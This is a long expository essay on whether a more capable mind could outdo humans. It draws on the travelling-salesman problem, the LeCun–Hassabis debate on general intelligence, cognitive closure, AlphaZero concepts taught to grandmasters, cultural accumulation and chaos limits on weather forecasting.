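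Someone on Bostrom's side can use this to argue that a mind that tends to notice such shortcuts isn't just doing the same thing faster. For 30 cities, it gets an answer that a much faster mind without the shortcut would wait millions of years for. Deutsch can reply that the difference was in knowledge, which can pass from one mind to another. The method takes about a page to explain, and once a slow mind has learned it, the advantage is gone.

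I think both are right, because finding a method and following it are different abilities. Deutsch's reply shows that people can use a method that a better mind discovers if it is short enough to learn, but not that they would have discovered it themselves. The example also can't show that any method is beyond human discovery, since two people published this one. The fast mind might also have found it if it had spent some of its time looking for a better method instead of checking trips.

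Better methods may have limits too. Held and Karp's method still takes more than twice as many steps with each added city, and 100 cities would take about 10³⁴ steps. Nobody has found a method that avoids this kind of growth on every map, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. If they are right, a superintelligence couldn't find one either. On many real maps, however, programs have found trips through tens of thousands of places and proved them the shortest, because those maps have patterns the programs can exploit.

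### LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025, two leading AI researchers had a similar argument in public, which The Decoder reported in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS" and Deepmind CEO Hassabis fires back publicly*. Yann LeCun, who was then leaving Meta, told a podcast that general intelligence does not exist. He said people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, but human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to humans. He gave chess as an example of something people do badly.

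Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted the no free lunch theorem's lesson that a finite system has to specialise to some degree in the problems it is likely to meet. But he calls a system general if its architecture could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He thinks human brains and the large models behind modern AI are approximately such systems. He also found it amazing that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess, science and the Boeing 747.

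Hassabis's view of brains is close to the first half of Deutsch's argument, and LeCun doesn't need to deny it. Hassabis describes what a brain could learn with unlimited resources, while LeCun describes how well it performs with the resources it has. They disagree about which of these should be called "general".

Two months later, LeCun and three co-authors developed his side in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They deny that they have confused the two kinds of intelligence, because they think humans have neither. They doubt that brains are even approximately equivalent to Turing machines. They argue that even if brains are, people have finite memory, time and attention, so they can deal with only a tiny fraction of possible problems. People feel general because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

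The sliver is tiny. In an earlier interview, AI Podcast's *Yann LeCun*, LeCun used Boolean functions to argue that humans are specialised. A Boolean function is a rule that gives a yes or a no for every combination of some yes-or-no inputs. Two inputs have 4 combinations, so there are 2⁴ = 16 rules. Three inputs have 8 combinations and 256 rules. Ten inputs have 1,024 combinations and 2¹⁰²⁴ rules, a number with 309 digits.

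Nearly all these rules have no pattern, so the only way to store one is to list its answers. For 300 inputs, the list would have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ lines, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. So no mind that could physically exist could handle more than a tiny fraction of these rules. Counting them shows that humans aren't universal, but it gives no reason to think that another mind would do much better. It would be more useful to know whether some *patterned* problems are easy for another mind and hopeless for people.

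### Is Magnus Carlsen any good at chess?

Goldfeder and colleagues offer chess as a problem of this kind. Many people regard Magnus Carlsen as the greatest player ever, so he represents the best of human adaptation to chess. Yet ordinary computers can run programs that play much better than him, and such programs are no longer especially hard to write. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that humans are generally bad at chess and that Carlsen is good only by human standards. They add that many animals do things that people can't do well, such as finding their way by echoes.

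This is a fair warning against treating the best human performance as the best possible, but it doesn't show that Carlsen is bad at chess by an objective standard. Goldfeder and colleagues compare him with computers, and a future program might make today's programs look just as weak. Perfect play would be a better standard. Computers have worked out the correct result for every position with seven or fewer pieces, and a strong human player gets many of those positions right and some wrong.

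Chess also doesn't obviously require a kind of thinking that people lack. LeCun himself says that people do badly because they are too slow at exploring the tree of possible moves and have too little memory for it. Speed and memory are the two limits that Deutsch accepts. Carlsen could in principle follow a chess program's instructions with pencil and paper and make the same moves. If the program examines 50 million positions in the second it takes to choose a move, and he needs a minute for each position, his first move would take him 95 years.

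Deutsch can describe this as the same thinking done more slowly, but a player who takes 95 years over one move loses on time. With a computer's help, Carlsen could play as well as any program, and so could a child. It would be strange to say that the child had become good at chess, but the child would win, and for many purposes only winning matters. The answer depends on whether we are asking about a person's own ability or about what the person can get done.

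Goldfeder and colleagues want AI researchers to stop aiming at generality and pursue what they call superhuman adaptable intelligence. Such a system could learn to exceed humans at anything humans can do, and could also learn useful tasks that humans can't do. Goldfeder and colleagues measure this intelligence by how quickly a system acquires new skills, which is different from how fast it runs, so they can use this measure and still criticize the idea that minds differ only in speed. A learner that needs ten examples instead of ten million may be making better use of each one, just as Held and Karp's method makes better use of each step.

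Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that finite resources favour specialists. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, succeeded because its makers designed and trained it for that one task, and they expect that a system that also had to fold laundry would predict proteins less well. If so, a mind that surpassed people in one field wouldn't necessarily surpass them in others, and there might be no single scale of intelligence on which it ranked above humans. However, this argument is about the best way to use a fixed amount of resources. A mind with far more resources could beat a human specialist at predicting protein shapes while using only a fraction of them on that task.

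Their argument that humans are specialised implies that much of what intelligence can do lies outside the human range, although it might seem to support the relativity claim because it describes human intelligence as a set of skills for human survival. Goldfeder and colleagues leave open what makes a task useful, and mention economic value and agreement within a society as possible standards. Both would normally be human standards. Folding a protein that no person could fold may serve a human purpose, but a bat's echolocation helps the bat regardless of what people want.

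### "In principle" or "within a lifetime"?

Deutsch hasn't always used "in principle" so broadly. In *The Fabric of Reality* (1997), he wrote that quantum computers can perform types of computation that are impossible "even in principle" on any Turing machine. A 1999 reviewer of the book was confused by this, because researchers do simulate quantum computers on ordinary ones, although the simulation needs exponentially more time or equipment. For 50 quantum bits, the quantum counterpart of ordinary bits, the obvious method keeps track of 2⁵⁰ numbers, or about 10¹⁵, and each additional quantum bit doubles the total.

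Deutsch explains a few pages later that by universality he means the ability to imitate other machines without impracticably large resources. By this standard, an ordinary Turing machine isn't universal, and presumably a brain isn't either, unless it works as a quantum computer. Deutsch could reply that people can build quantum computers, but then his conclusion would depend on people's ability to add new hardware, and much less on the claim that brains can run any program.

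That ability needs limits for the argument to be informative. If people may borrow any equipment, including whatever makes another mind better than theirs, then no mind can have a wider range than people do, more or less by definition. Similarly, a man with a crane can lift anything the crane can lift. This is important, since people do build cranes, but it doesn't show how much he can lift without one.

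A single unaided lifetime is too strict a measure of what humans can do. Someone who spent one second on each step, day and night for 50 years, would complete about 1.6 billion steps. That is enough to find the shortest trip through 13 cities by checking every route, or through 21 by Held and Karp's method. But people don't work alone or start from nothing. Calculus took centuries to develop, though a teenager can now learn its main ideas in a year. Science is something like what Bostrom calls a collective intelligence, and it can do work that would take one person more than a lifetime.

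A philosopher asking whether human thought has permanent limits can reasonably consider what people could work out in principle, because an obstacle that disappears with more time or better tools isn't permanent. But a test of whether intelligence is useful has to take time into account, because most goals have deadlines. For example, a guppy gains nothing by working out where the pike cichlid is hiding if it does so a second too late.

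Weather forecasting is a good example. During the First World War, the mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson calculated by hand how the weather over part of Europe should have changed in six hours one day in 1910. The calculation took him about six weeks, and the result was badly wrong. Even a perfect calculation at that speed would have been useless as a forecast, because the weather would already have passed. He imagined a hall where 64,000 people did the sums together, just fast enough to keep up with the weather. Computers later did the same sort of arithmetic in time for people to close a port or bring in a harvest.

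The computers did what Richardson did, only faster, yet nobody could have issued a numerical forecast without them. So "only faster" is no reason to expect a more capable mind to be less useful. Enough extra speed makes it possible to meet deadlines that were impossible to meet before. The travelling-salesman example shows that a better method can achieve even more, and that a slower mind can sometimes catch up by learning it. Deutsch may still be right that people could do everything the better mind did if they had unlimited time and the right tools, but a sailor deciding whether to leave port this afternoon needs the forecast by lunchtime.

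## Could a more capable mind understand what humans cannot?

A more capable mind might know things that no person could grasp, however patiently it explained them. Such knowledge would differ from a computer's weather forecast, which a sailor can understand even if no person could have produced it in time. A dog cannot be taught what an electron is, and people may be in the same position with other truths. This kind of limit is called cognitive closure. Deutsch rejects the idea that people have such a limit because he thinks they can create any explanation. If he is wrong, a mind that could grasp those truths could do something that people could not do with any amount of extra time.

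### Problems and mysteries

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguishes problems, which people haven't solved but could, from mysteries, which human biology prevents them from ever solving. How parents pass traits to their offspring was a problem until biologists discovered the structure of DNA. Chomsky draws an analogy with language. He thinks children have an inborn faculty that lets them learn certain types of language and prevents them from learning others. He suggests that an inborn "science-forming faculty" likewise lets people discover some theories and keeps others out of reach. As Vlerick (2014) explains in *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure*, Chomsky doubts that anyone can draw a sharp line between problems and mysteries, so he can't tell us which unsolved questions are mysteries.

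In 1989, the philosopher Colin McGinn defined a type of mind as cognitively closed to a property if its "concept-forming procedures" cannot extend to a grasp of that property (quoted in Vlerick and Boudry, 2017, *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*). The property can still be real. For example, no monkey can form the concept of an electron, although its body is full of them. McGinn regards monkey and human minds as biological products that suit some tasks better than others, and he sees no reason why human minds should suit every task.

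McGinn's main example is consciousness. He thinks brains have some natural property that explains how grey tissue produces the experience of seeing red, but that people can't discover it. They can observe their experiences by looking inward and brain cells by examining a brain, but neither method shows them the property that links the two. McGinn suspects that people understand things by identifying simple elements and the laws that combine them, as in geometry or grammar, and that consciousness doesn't work like this. Vlerick objects that sciences based on statistics, such as epidemiology, don't seem to follow this pattern either, yet people can do them.

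In the more recent *Cognitive Closure Generalized*, McGinn calls closure a biological law that applies to every organism. Like Wolpert, he argues that thinking uses too much energy for evolution to provide many abilities an animal doesn't need. He accepts that people know much that they don't need for survival, but calls this knowledge a by-product of useful abilities. That makes it hard to predict what people can't understand, since particle physics would once have seemed a good candidate. Many of the limits he lists are also easy to get around. People can't remember a long number or follow a very complicated sentence, but they can write the number down and split the sentence up.

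### Mathematics in finite strings

Wolpert also looks for a limit in the form of human knowledge. Every statement in mathematics is a finite string of symbols from a finite set, such as the five symbols in "1 + 1 = 2". A proof is a finite sequence of such statements, and physicists use mathematics to state the laws of nature. Human language has the same form, so Wolpert suspects that the form reflects a human limit. An ant that could describe the world only in scent trails might think it lucky to have exactly the ability needed to describe the world. People may be making the same mistake when they assume that strings of symbols are enough.

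Wolpert is interested in ideas that nobody could have, not just facts that nobody can find out. No one will ever know how many cells a particular dinosaur had, but anyone can understand the question. A paramecium, a single-celled organism, can't even have the idea of a question. Wolpert asks whether understanding reality requires other ideas, just as basic, that people can't form. He can't give an example, because any idea he could describe would be one that people can form. The closest he comes is to wonder what mathematics would be like if proofs could be infinitely long, or have several dimensions instead of running in a line.

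Nearly all the points on a continuous line have no finite description of their own in any given language. We could number every possible finite string by listing the shortest first and putting strings of equal length in alphabetical order, but Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that no numbered list can include all the real numbers, which correspond to the points on the line. A finite string can still describe these points as a group, as "all the points on this line" does. Wolpert accepts that mathematicians can reason about infinite things in this way, but he thinks they are only referring to something their minds can't contain.

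The restriction to finite strings of symbols may not be specific to humans. Turing argued in 1936 that someone doing a calculation can use only a finite number of different symbols, because in an infinite set some would be too alike to tell apart. Any creature whose senses have limited precision would have the same difficulty. DNA, a string written in four chemical letters, also carried information for billions of years before anyone spoke. A much more capable mind might therefore use finite strings too, only longer ones. This weakens Wolpert's suggestion that people use finite strings only because that is how they talk, though it doesn't prove that such strings can describe everything in the world.

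Wolpert also has a statistical argument, which he admits is crude. No other species can understand even human science, so none of them can understand the whole of reality. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule that if something has been true in all *n* cases so far, the chance that it will be true in the next is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). With a million species, this gives a 99.9999 per cent chance that humans can't understand the whole of reality either. But the same calculation would make it almost certain that humans can't do long division, because no other species can. The rule is unreliable here because we already know that humans differ from other species in relevant ways.

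Wolpert's argument also seems to undermine itself, since his essay is a finite string of symbols and might miss whatever would refute it. He replies that mathematicians are in a similar position. Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent system of axioms powerful enough for arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, yet mathematicians still sensibly trust their proofs. Wolpert concludes that the mere possibility of a mistake is no reason to reject an argument. That is reasonable, but by the same reasoning, the mere possibility that human science misses most of reality is no reason to believe that it does.

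### Asking someone cleverer

Wolpert suggests several ways to investigate the question. People might build a computer that can do things no Turing machine can, or attach devices to their brains that give them new abilities. They might hear from extraterrestrials, or learn to communicate with whales, or with forests if trees turn out to communicate with one another. They might also create more intelligent successors, by altering living things or building AI systems, whose interactions could become impossible for people to predict. He expects such successors within 50 to 100 years and says "we can simply ask our question of them".

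A successor might say that people can't conceive of most of reality, but people would need some reason to believe it. Wolpert points out that events people call random might be predictable to a mind with the right abilities. If the successor could repeatedly predict when a particular radioactive atom would decay, it would clearly know something that human physicists don't. But this wouldn't show that the physicists were incapable of learning it. To find out, the successor would have to try to teach them.

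### Using a theory without picturing it

Vlerick and Boudry think that McGinn confuses two meanings of "understanding". People have representational access to something if they can produce an accurate theory of it. They have imaginative understanding if the theory also makes intuitive sense to them. McGinn claims that the true theory of consciousness is inaccessible to humans, but his evidence is largely that the link between mind and brain seems miraculous to them. That is evidence about their intuitions, and people can have an accurate theory without finding it intuitive.

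*The end of science?* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020) gives the example of a tesseract, the four-dimensional equivalent of a cube. Hardly anyone can picture one, but it is easy to work out how many corners and edges it has. Moving a square at right angles to itself produces a cube, and moving a cube in a fourth direction produces a tesseract. The cube has 8 corners at the start and 8 at the end, so the tesseract has 16. It also has the cube's 12 edges at the start, another 12 at the end, and 8 that the corners trace out as they move, which makes 32.

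Quantum mechanics, the theory of matter and light at very small scales, is a more serious example. It assigns each way an event can happen a number called an amplitude, which can be negative or, more generally, complex. To find the probability of the event, a physicist adds the amplitudes and squares the size of the total. Suppose a particle of light can reach either of two detectors, A and B, by two routes. The amplitudes for A are ½ and −½, which add to 0, so the particle never arrives there. The amplitudes for B are ½ and ½, which add to 1, so it always arrives at B. If someone blocks one route, only one amplitude remains for each detector, and its square is ¼. The particle now reaches A a quarter of the time, although it never did when both routes were open.

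This is very odd, since closing a road to a town doesn't normally bring more visitors. But anyone who can add and square these numbers gets an answer that experiments confirm. People therefore have representational access to quantum phenomena even though, as the physicist Richard Feynman said, nobody understands quantum mechanics. Boudry and colleagues add that imaginative understanding can improve with practice. A beginner has to trust the mathematics, whereas an expert often senses that a result is wrong before finding the mistake. It once seemed just as absurd that the Earth moves or that solid objects are mostly empty space.

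McGinn could reply that physicists found quantum mechanics bewildering but had a successful theory, whereas we have no such theory of consciousness. He could argue that a human limitation best explains centuries of failure to find one. This is a better argument than the appeal to bewilderment, but the failure has other possible explanations. Detailed brain research is recent, and the question about consciousness may rest on a false assumption, as a question about how the soul enters the body would if there were no souls.

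Even if people and a more capable mind had the same equations, a difference in imaginative understanding could matter. A mind that found quantum mechanics as natural as people find falling apples might see at once which experiment to try or which molecule to make. Vlerick and Boudry show that people don't need imaginative understanding to have a true theory, but it could help them find one.

### Instruments, notation and other people

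Vlerick also objects that arguments for closure consider only the unaided mind. McGinn compares trying to solve certain philosophical problems to trying to fly by flapping one's arms, and Vlerick replies that people can fly by using aeroplanes.

Instruments convert things that people can't sense into things they can. X-ray film turns invisible radiation into a picture, and litmus paper turns acidity into a colour. A chemist can use litmus to identify acids reliably without acquiring a new sense. Vlerick emphasises the difference between a representation and what it represents. A bat can locate a fly by echoes, and a frog can locate the same fly by sight. A creature that can't use one representation of something may therefore be able to use another. In quantum mechanics, for instance, physicists can replace amplitudes with Wigner functions, which resemble ordinary probabilities except that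 they can be negative, and get the same predictions.

Notation extends memory and makes new steps possible. Sixteenth-century mathematicians used long passages of prose to explain how to solve cubic equations. A student can now follow the method in a few lines of symbols, because these record much that a reader once had to remember. Tools can also help people overcome strong intuitions. Immanuel Kant thought that the human mind had to treat space and time as independent and absolute, but Einstein used mathematics to develop a theory in which they are neither.

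A group that divides its work can know more than any of its members. Boudry and colleagues say that probably no scientist understands every detail of the discovery of the Higgs boson, a particle that physicists detected in 2012, but that the scientific community does. Someone who read 250 words a minute, eight hours a day for 60 years, would read about 2.6 billion words. If the shortest statement of a theory were 10 billion words long, no one could read it all, but four people could divide it between them. Perhaps none of them would understand how the parts fit together, whereas a mind that could hold the whole theory might. The philosopher Daniel Dennett thinks it is a prejudice to assume that understanding must belong to an individual. He seems right about building a particle detector, but a group can use a theory without any member having the insight that the whole theory would give.

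Boudry and colleagues imagine extraterrestrial visitors 40,000 years ago concluding that humans could never understand curved space-time, because human brains had evolved to deal with slow objects in weak gravity. The visitors would have been wrong, even though human biology has hardly changed since. This is a good reason to distrust confident predictions about what people will never understand.

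But tools help only a mind that can use them. A monkey given a blackboard doesn't learn algebra. Wolpert suspects that writing, computers and culture have greatly enlarged the abilities people started with but may not have added any wholly new ones. Boudry and colleagues demand that believers in closure show that no possible combination of tools would help. That would be hard to show, but nobody has shown that some combination of tools would let people reach every truth either. Vlerick concludes that human biology limits how people think, but that these limits don't imply that any part of the world is permanently closed to them. This conclusion is more modest and easier to defend.

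### Animals that cannot ask the question

Dennett and the philosopher Uriah Kriegel reject the comparison with animals for a different reason. A monkey can't understand an answer about electrons, but it can't understand the question either. People can ask how the brain produces consciousness, and Kriegel thinks understanding a question always involves understanding its possible answers. Dennett imagines a library of every possible book, one of which must be the best explanation of consciousness in fewer than 500 pages of short English sentences. If people can understand all such sentences, he asks, why couldn't they understand that book?

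In *On an Argument from Analogy for the Possibility of Human Cognitive Closure*, Demircioglu (2016) defends McGinn by distinguishing linguistic from non-linguistic closure. In linguistic closure, an animal can't grasp a property because it can't understand questions about it. In non-linguistic closure, the animal's ability to understand questions is irrelevant. Dennett and Kriegel's argument applies only to the first kind, so animals' non-linguistic closure can still support the idea that humans, too, are unable to grasp some properties.

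Demircioglu also points out how little it takes to understand a question. Someone who asks what physicists mean by "space-time" has asked a question about space-time, but may be far from understanding space-time itself. Many philosophers think people can ask what it is like to be a bat but can never know the answer, though Dennett disagrees.

Dennett's library argument has other weaknesses. A reader can understand every sentence of a long proof and still not see why the conclusion follows. The library also contains only finite strings of symbols, so the argument works only if the answer can take that form, which Wolpert questions. And although the library has a best book on every subject, some of those books might not be very good.

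Demircioglu's defence is convincing partly because it claims so little. He compares McGinn's argument with the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid's suggestion that other planets might have life because they resemble the Earth. Such an analogy can make a possibility worth taking seriously, but it can't establish whether human closure exists or whether consciousness is an example.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

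Chess offers a small-scale test of whether people can learn from a mind that is better than theirs at something. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, became far stronger than any human by playing against itself, without studying human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found that the program had still developed internal patterns corresponding to many human chess concepts. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked for concepts that people didn't already have.

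AlphaZero's neural network produces thousands of internal numbers for each position. Schut and colleagues searched for sets of weights, mostly zeros, that made the weighted sum of these numbers higher along AlphaZero's preferred sequence of moves than along worse ones. They treated each set as a possible concept, then filtered the sets in two ways.

The first filter tested whether a concept was teachable. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the teacher in fewer than 20 per cent of the positions illustrating the concept. The researchers trained it on some of these positions, tested it on others, and compared it with a student trained on random positions. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts. The second filter kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games could reproduce it more accurately than patterns from human games. It removed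 27.1 per cent of the remainder, leaving 17 or 18 of every 1,000 possible concepts.

The human students were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's preferred moves in the same puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. They received no names or descriptions of the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

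| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

All four improved, and their combined score rose from 25 per cent to 47 per cent. They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn's advance weakened the protection around Black's king, which later allowed White to give up a queen, normally valued at nine points, for a bishop and a knight, normally valued at six together. These ideas were familiar individually but not in combination. The grandmaster solved none of four puzzles based on this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

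The results suggest that even the best human players can learn from a stronger one without an explanation in words. But the evidence is limited, because the study had only four players and no comparison group that tried the second set of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's moves. The later puzzles may have been easier, or the players may simply have learned to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge these possibilities, though they think experienced grandmasters already look for unusual ideas.

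The study can't show that people could learn everything AlphaZero knows, because the researchers kept only concepts that another program could learn. It also doesn't show that the other 97.6 per cent of concepts were beyond human understanding, since some were probably familiar and others may have applied to only one position. Chess can't reveal the kind of inconceivable idea that interests Wolpert, because people invented the game and can write any position or move as a finite string.

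### A wall or a swamp?

Boudry and colleagues suggest that if human knowledge has limits, reaching them may feel more like sinking into a swamp than hitting a wall. Each advance would take more effort than the last, but progress would never become impossible. People slowed in this way would find it hard to tell whether an absolute limit lay further ahead.

A long history of failure doesn't show that a problem is beyond human understanding. Mathematicians failed for more than 350 years to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles completed a proof in 1994, using ideas that didn't exist in Fermat's time. Partial results are better evidence than the length of the search. If researchers can solve simpler versions of a problem, rule out some answers or make better predictions, they are probably making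 slow progress. If decades of work with new tools produced none of these, it would become more plausible that the problem is beyond human understanding, though a badly framed question could have the same effect.

A proof of impossibility would be stronger evidence. In 1837, Pierre Wantzel proved that nobody can divide every angle into three equal parts using only a compass and an unmarked straightedge. He could prove this because the rules specify exactly what each tool can do. Nobody has a comparable description of the human mind, and people keep inventing tools. With a marked ruler, for example, they can divide any angle into three equal parts.

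Boudry and colleagues add that McGinn would need to know a great deal about consciousness to prove that people can't understand it. That is a problem for his example, but people can sometimes prove a task impossible without being able to do it, as Wantzel did. In principle, people could also learn from someone else's success that they were missing something.

A teaching experiment could provide better evidence than philosophical argument alone. Researchers could select ideas that help many machines make correct predictions, without excluding those that seem hard to teach. They could then try to teach the ideas to people over several years, using different notations, instruments and teams, and compare these learners with people who had practiced as much without access to the ideas. Gradual improvement would suggest that the ideas are hard for people to learn but not beyond them. If machines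 of many designs learned an idea easily while people never did better than chance, even on its simplest parts, that would be good evidence that humans cannot understand it, although a better notation might still make it understandable.

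## Does more intelligence widen what can be done in the world?

A mind could understand far more than people do without being able to do more. For example, an astronomer who can predict an eclipse to the second still can't postpone it. An agent's domain of action is the range of outcomes it can foresee, aim at and bring about, so greater intelligence widens this domain only if it lets the agent bring about new outcomes on purpose.

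A large effect on the world is not evidence of a large domain of action. More than two billion years ago, bacteria that lived on sunlight released oxygen into the air, which transformed the planet, but no bacterium foresaw or intended this. The factory owners who first burned coal weren't trying to warm the climate either.

### How large a goal can be

In *The Computational Boundary of a “Self”*, the biologist Michael Levin (2019) proposes comparing the goals of very different creatures by their "cognitive light cones". An agent's cone encloses the events that it can "measure, model, and try to affect". The cone extends through space and time, and its size is the scale of the largest goal the agent can pursue. The name comes from physics, where an event's light cone contains everything the event could influence without a signal travelling faster than light. *Biology, Buddhism, and AI* presents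 the idea as an alternative to measures designed for one type of animal, which are little help in comparing an octopus with a dog.

The gut bacterium *E. coli* swims towards sugar by comparing the concentration now with the concentration a few seconds ago. If it is rising, the bacterium keeps going. Otherwise it soon tumbles and sets off in a random direction. Its goal covers a fraction of a millimetre and a few seconds. A dog can go back to a bone it buried yesterday or wait all afternoon for its owner, so its goals may cover a neighbourhood and a few days, but nobody has seen a dog prepare for next summer. A person can save for a pension or plant oaks for people not yet born. The masons who began Cologne Cathedral in 1248 can't have expected to see it finished, and it was not completed until 1880.

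Levin uses "goal" as engineers do, for a state that a system keeps working to reach or maintain. A thermostat has a goal in this sense. Anyone who thinks a goal requires wanting something will doubt that the bacterium has one, but can still use the cone to compare dogs with people.

The cone measures the size of an agent's goals, not how well the agent achieves them. In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, Levin (2022) defines intelligence separately, as competence in reaching desirable states without getting stuck. A farmer who dances to bring rain to the whole county has a goal as large as that of an engineer who irrigates it, but only the engineer can water the fields. The domain of action is smaller than the cone because it leaves out everything an agent tries to do and can't.

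Levin's work suggests one way for a cone to grow. When researchers put a tadpole's eyes and jaws in the wrong places, the organs move along unusual paths until they form a largely normal frog's face. A salamander's tail grafted onto its flank slowly becomes more like a leg. No single cell represents the shape of a face or the length of a leg. Levin argues that cells can pursue these goals because they exchange signals and act as a group. If he is right, a group can have a larger domain than its members even if none of them becomes cleverer. Something similar might explain why humans have such a wide domain.

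### Toddlers, chimpanzees and orangutans

In a 2007 study in *Science*, the psychologist Esther Herrmann and colleagues tested whether people start life with better all-round intelligence than other apes. They gave the same tasks to 105 children aged about two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Some tasks were about the physical world, such as keeping track of a reward under a moving cup or telling from the noise which cup held food. Others were social, such as copying an adult's way of opening a tube or using someone's gaze to find a hidden object.

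Herrmann and colleagues compared young children, chimpanzees and orangutans on physical and social tasks. On the physical tasks, the children and the chimpanzees each succeeded about 68 per cent of the time, and the orangutans about 59 per cent. The chimpanzees did better than the children when they had to use a tool themselves. On the social tasks, the children succeeded about 74 per cent of the time and both kinds of ape about half as often. If humans were simply more intelligent in general, the children should have done better at everything. The researchers concluded that young humans have a special talent for learning from other people, which lets them acquire the rest of their culture's skills.

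The comparison slightly favours the children, because they had to follow the gaze of a member of their own species. It also covers only toddlers, and adults are far better than chimpanzees at physical problems. The study can't show how much of that later gap comes from what children learn from others and how much from brain development that continues until adulthood. Still, the results make it unlikely that a large early lead in reasoning about objects explains everything people go on to do.

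### Why Franklin's men starved

In *The Cultural Niche* (2011), Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich argue that people have spread across the world mainly because they inherit knowledge that nobody could work out alone. They point to European explorers who died in places where local people lived well. Sir John Franklin sailed for the Arctic in 1845 with well over a hundred men, and all of them died. They spent three winters in the ice, the last two near King William Island, in an area where Inuit had lived for centuries. The sailors had the same kind of brain as the Inuit and badly needed to learn how to survive there, but three winters weren't enough to work out what the Inuit knew.

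A stranger trying to live by hunting seals as the Inuit did would starve if they worked out only half of what it required. A hunter had to find the holes where seals come up to breathe, wait beside one without freezing, and hold on to a wounded seal. This required warm clothing sewn from the right skins and a harpoon with a head that came off in the animal. At home, the family needed a lamp that burned seal fat.

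Franklin's case has complications, because more than a hundred men are harder to feed than a few families, and illness may have weakened them. Roald Amundsen stayed on the same island from 1903 to 1905 with only six companions, learned from the Inuit how to dress and travel, and did well. He may not have been cleverer than Franklin, but he had fewer men to feed and good teachers.

The opposing view is that humans occupy a "cognitive niche". As *Psychedelics, Sociality, and Human Evolution* explains it, people adapt to more environments than other animals mainly by thinking, and natural selection favoured the ability to improvise solutions. The two views overlap. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* gives individual intelligence a key role in culture, because people have to invent ideas and choose which ones to copy. By doing this for many generations,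 a population of modest thinkers can produce things that no genius could alone, and even the dinner fork was improved gradually over a series of versions.

If each generation makes a technique 2 per cent better and passes it on, the technique is about seven times as good after 100 generations (1.02¹⁰⁰ ≈ 7.2). A genius who triples its quality but teaches nobody leaves the next generation where it began. If each generation makes the 2 per cent improvement but also forgets 3 per cent of what it knows, the population has about a third of its original skill after 100 generations. A cleverer population would make bigger improvements, but forgetting less could help just as much.

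Inventions also have to reach people who can use them. *The origins of human cumulative culture* (Migliano and Vinicius, 2022) traces humanity's unusual culture to the way hunter-gatherers live. They often share a camp with people who aren't relatives, and they move between camps, so a good idea can spread further than it would in a closed family group.

Relying on one's own reasoning is sometimes risky. Bitter manioc, a root that feeds many people in the tropics, contains cyanide, which cooks remove by long soaking and toasting. A sensible newcomer might stop once the root no longer tasted bitter, but amounts of cyanide too small to taste can still seriously harm a family that eats it for years. People who copied the whole recipe without understanding it would be safer. A chemist with a cyanide test could shorten the recipe safely, but only because the test provides information that can't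 be worked out from the taste.

Humans needed individual intelligence to widen the range of things they can do, since chimpanzees don't build up a science by living near people. But that intelligence was far from sufficient, because human brains have changed little since long before farming, while the things people can do have multiplied. A mind much better than ours at thinking, but starting with no tools or teachers, might be able to do fewer things than an ordinary person with a library and a telephone.

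### When thinking runs out of data

Some outcomes are hard to reach because nobody can foresee them. One example is a process that repeatedly multiplies a number between 0 and 1 by 10 and drops the digit before the decimal point. If the number begins 0.7316, the next results begin 0.316, 0.16 and 0.6. Someone who knows only those four decimals, however intelligent, can predict three steps but knows nothing about the fourth, which depends on the fifth decimal.

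This is a simple case of chaos, in which a tiny error about the present soon becomes a large error about the future. The weather behaves similarly. Suppose forecast errors double every 1.5 days, which is within the range meteorologists have estimated. If instruments become 1,000 times as accurate, the initial error needs about ten doublings, or 15 days, to grow back to its old size, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. The forecast therefore stays useful for about 15 days longer. In general, the gain in days is 1.5 × log₂ of the improvement in accuracy.

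| How many times more accurate the measurements are | Extra days of useful forecast |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 15 |
| 1,000,000 | 30 |
| 10²⁰ | 100 |

Each further 15 days of forecast requires another thousandfold improvement in accuracy. The table may overstate how much better measurements help. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors in small features, such as individual clouds, grow much faster than errors in large ones. If so, each improvement in accuracy extends the forecast by less than the one before, and there may be a date beyond which no measurements could help.

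A more capable mind could make better use of the available weather data, for example by correcting faults in the forecasting model or working out where one more weather balloon would reduce the error most. Once it had made the best possible use of that data, it would need more to improve its forecasts further, and because weather is chaotic, it would need enormous amounts for a small gain. This limit doesn't depend on human purposes. A goose can't know three months before it migrates what the wind will be like on the day, however clever it is.

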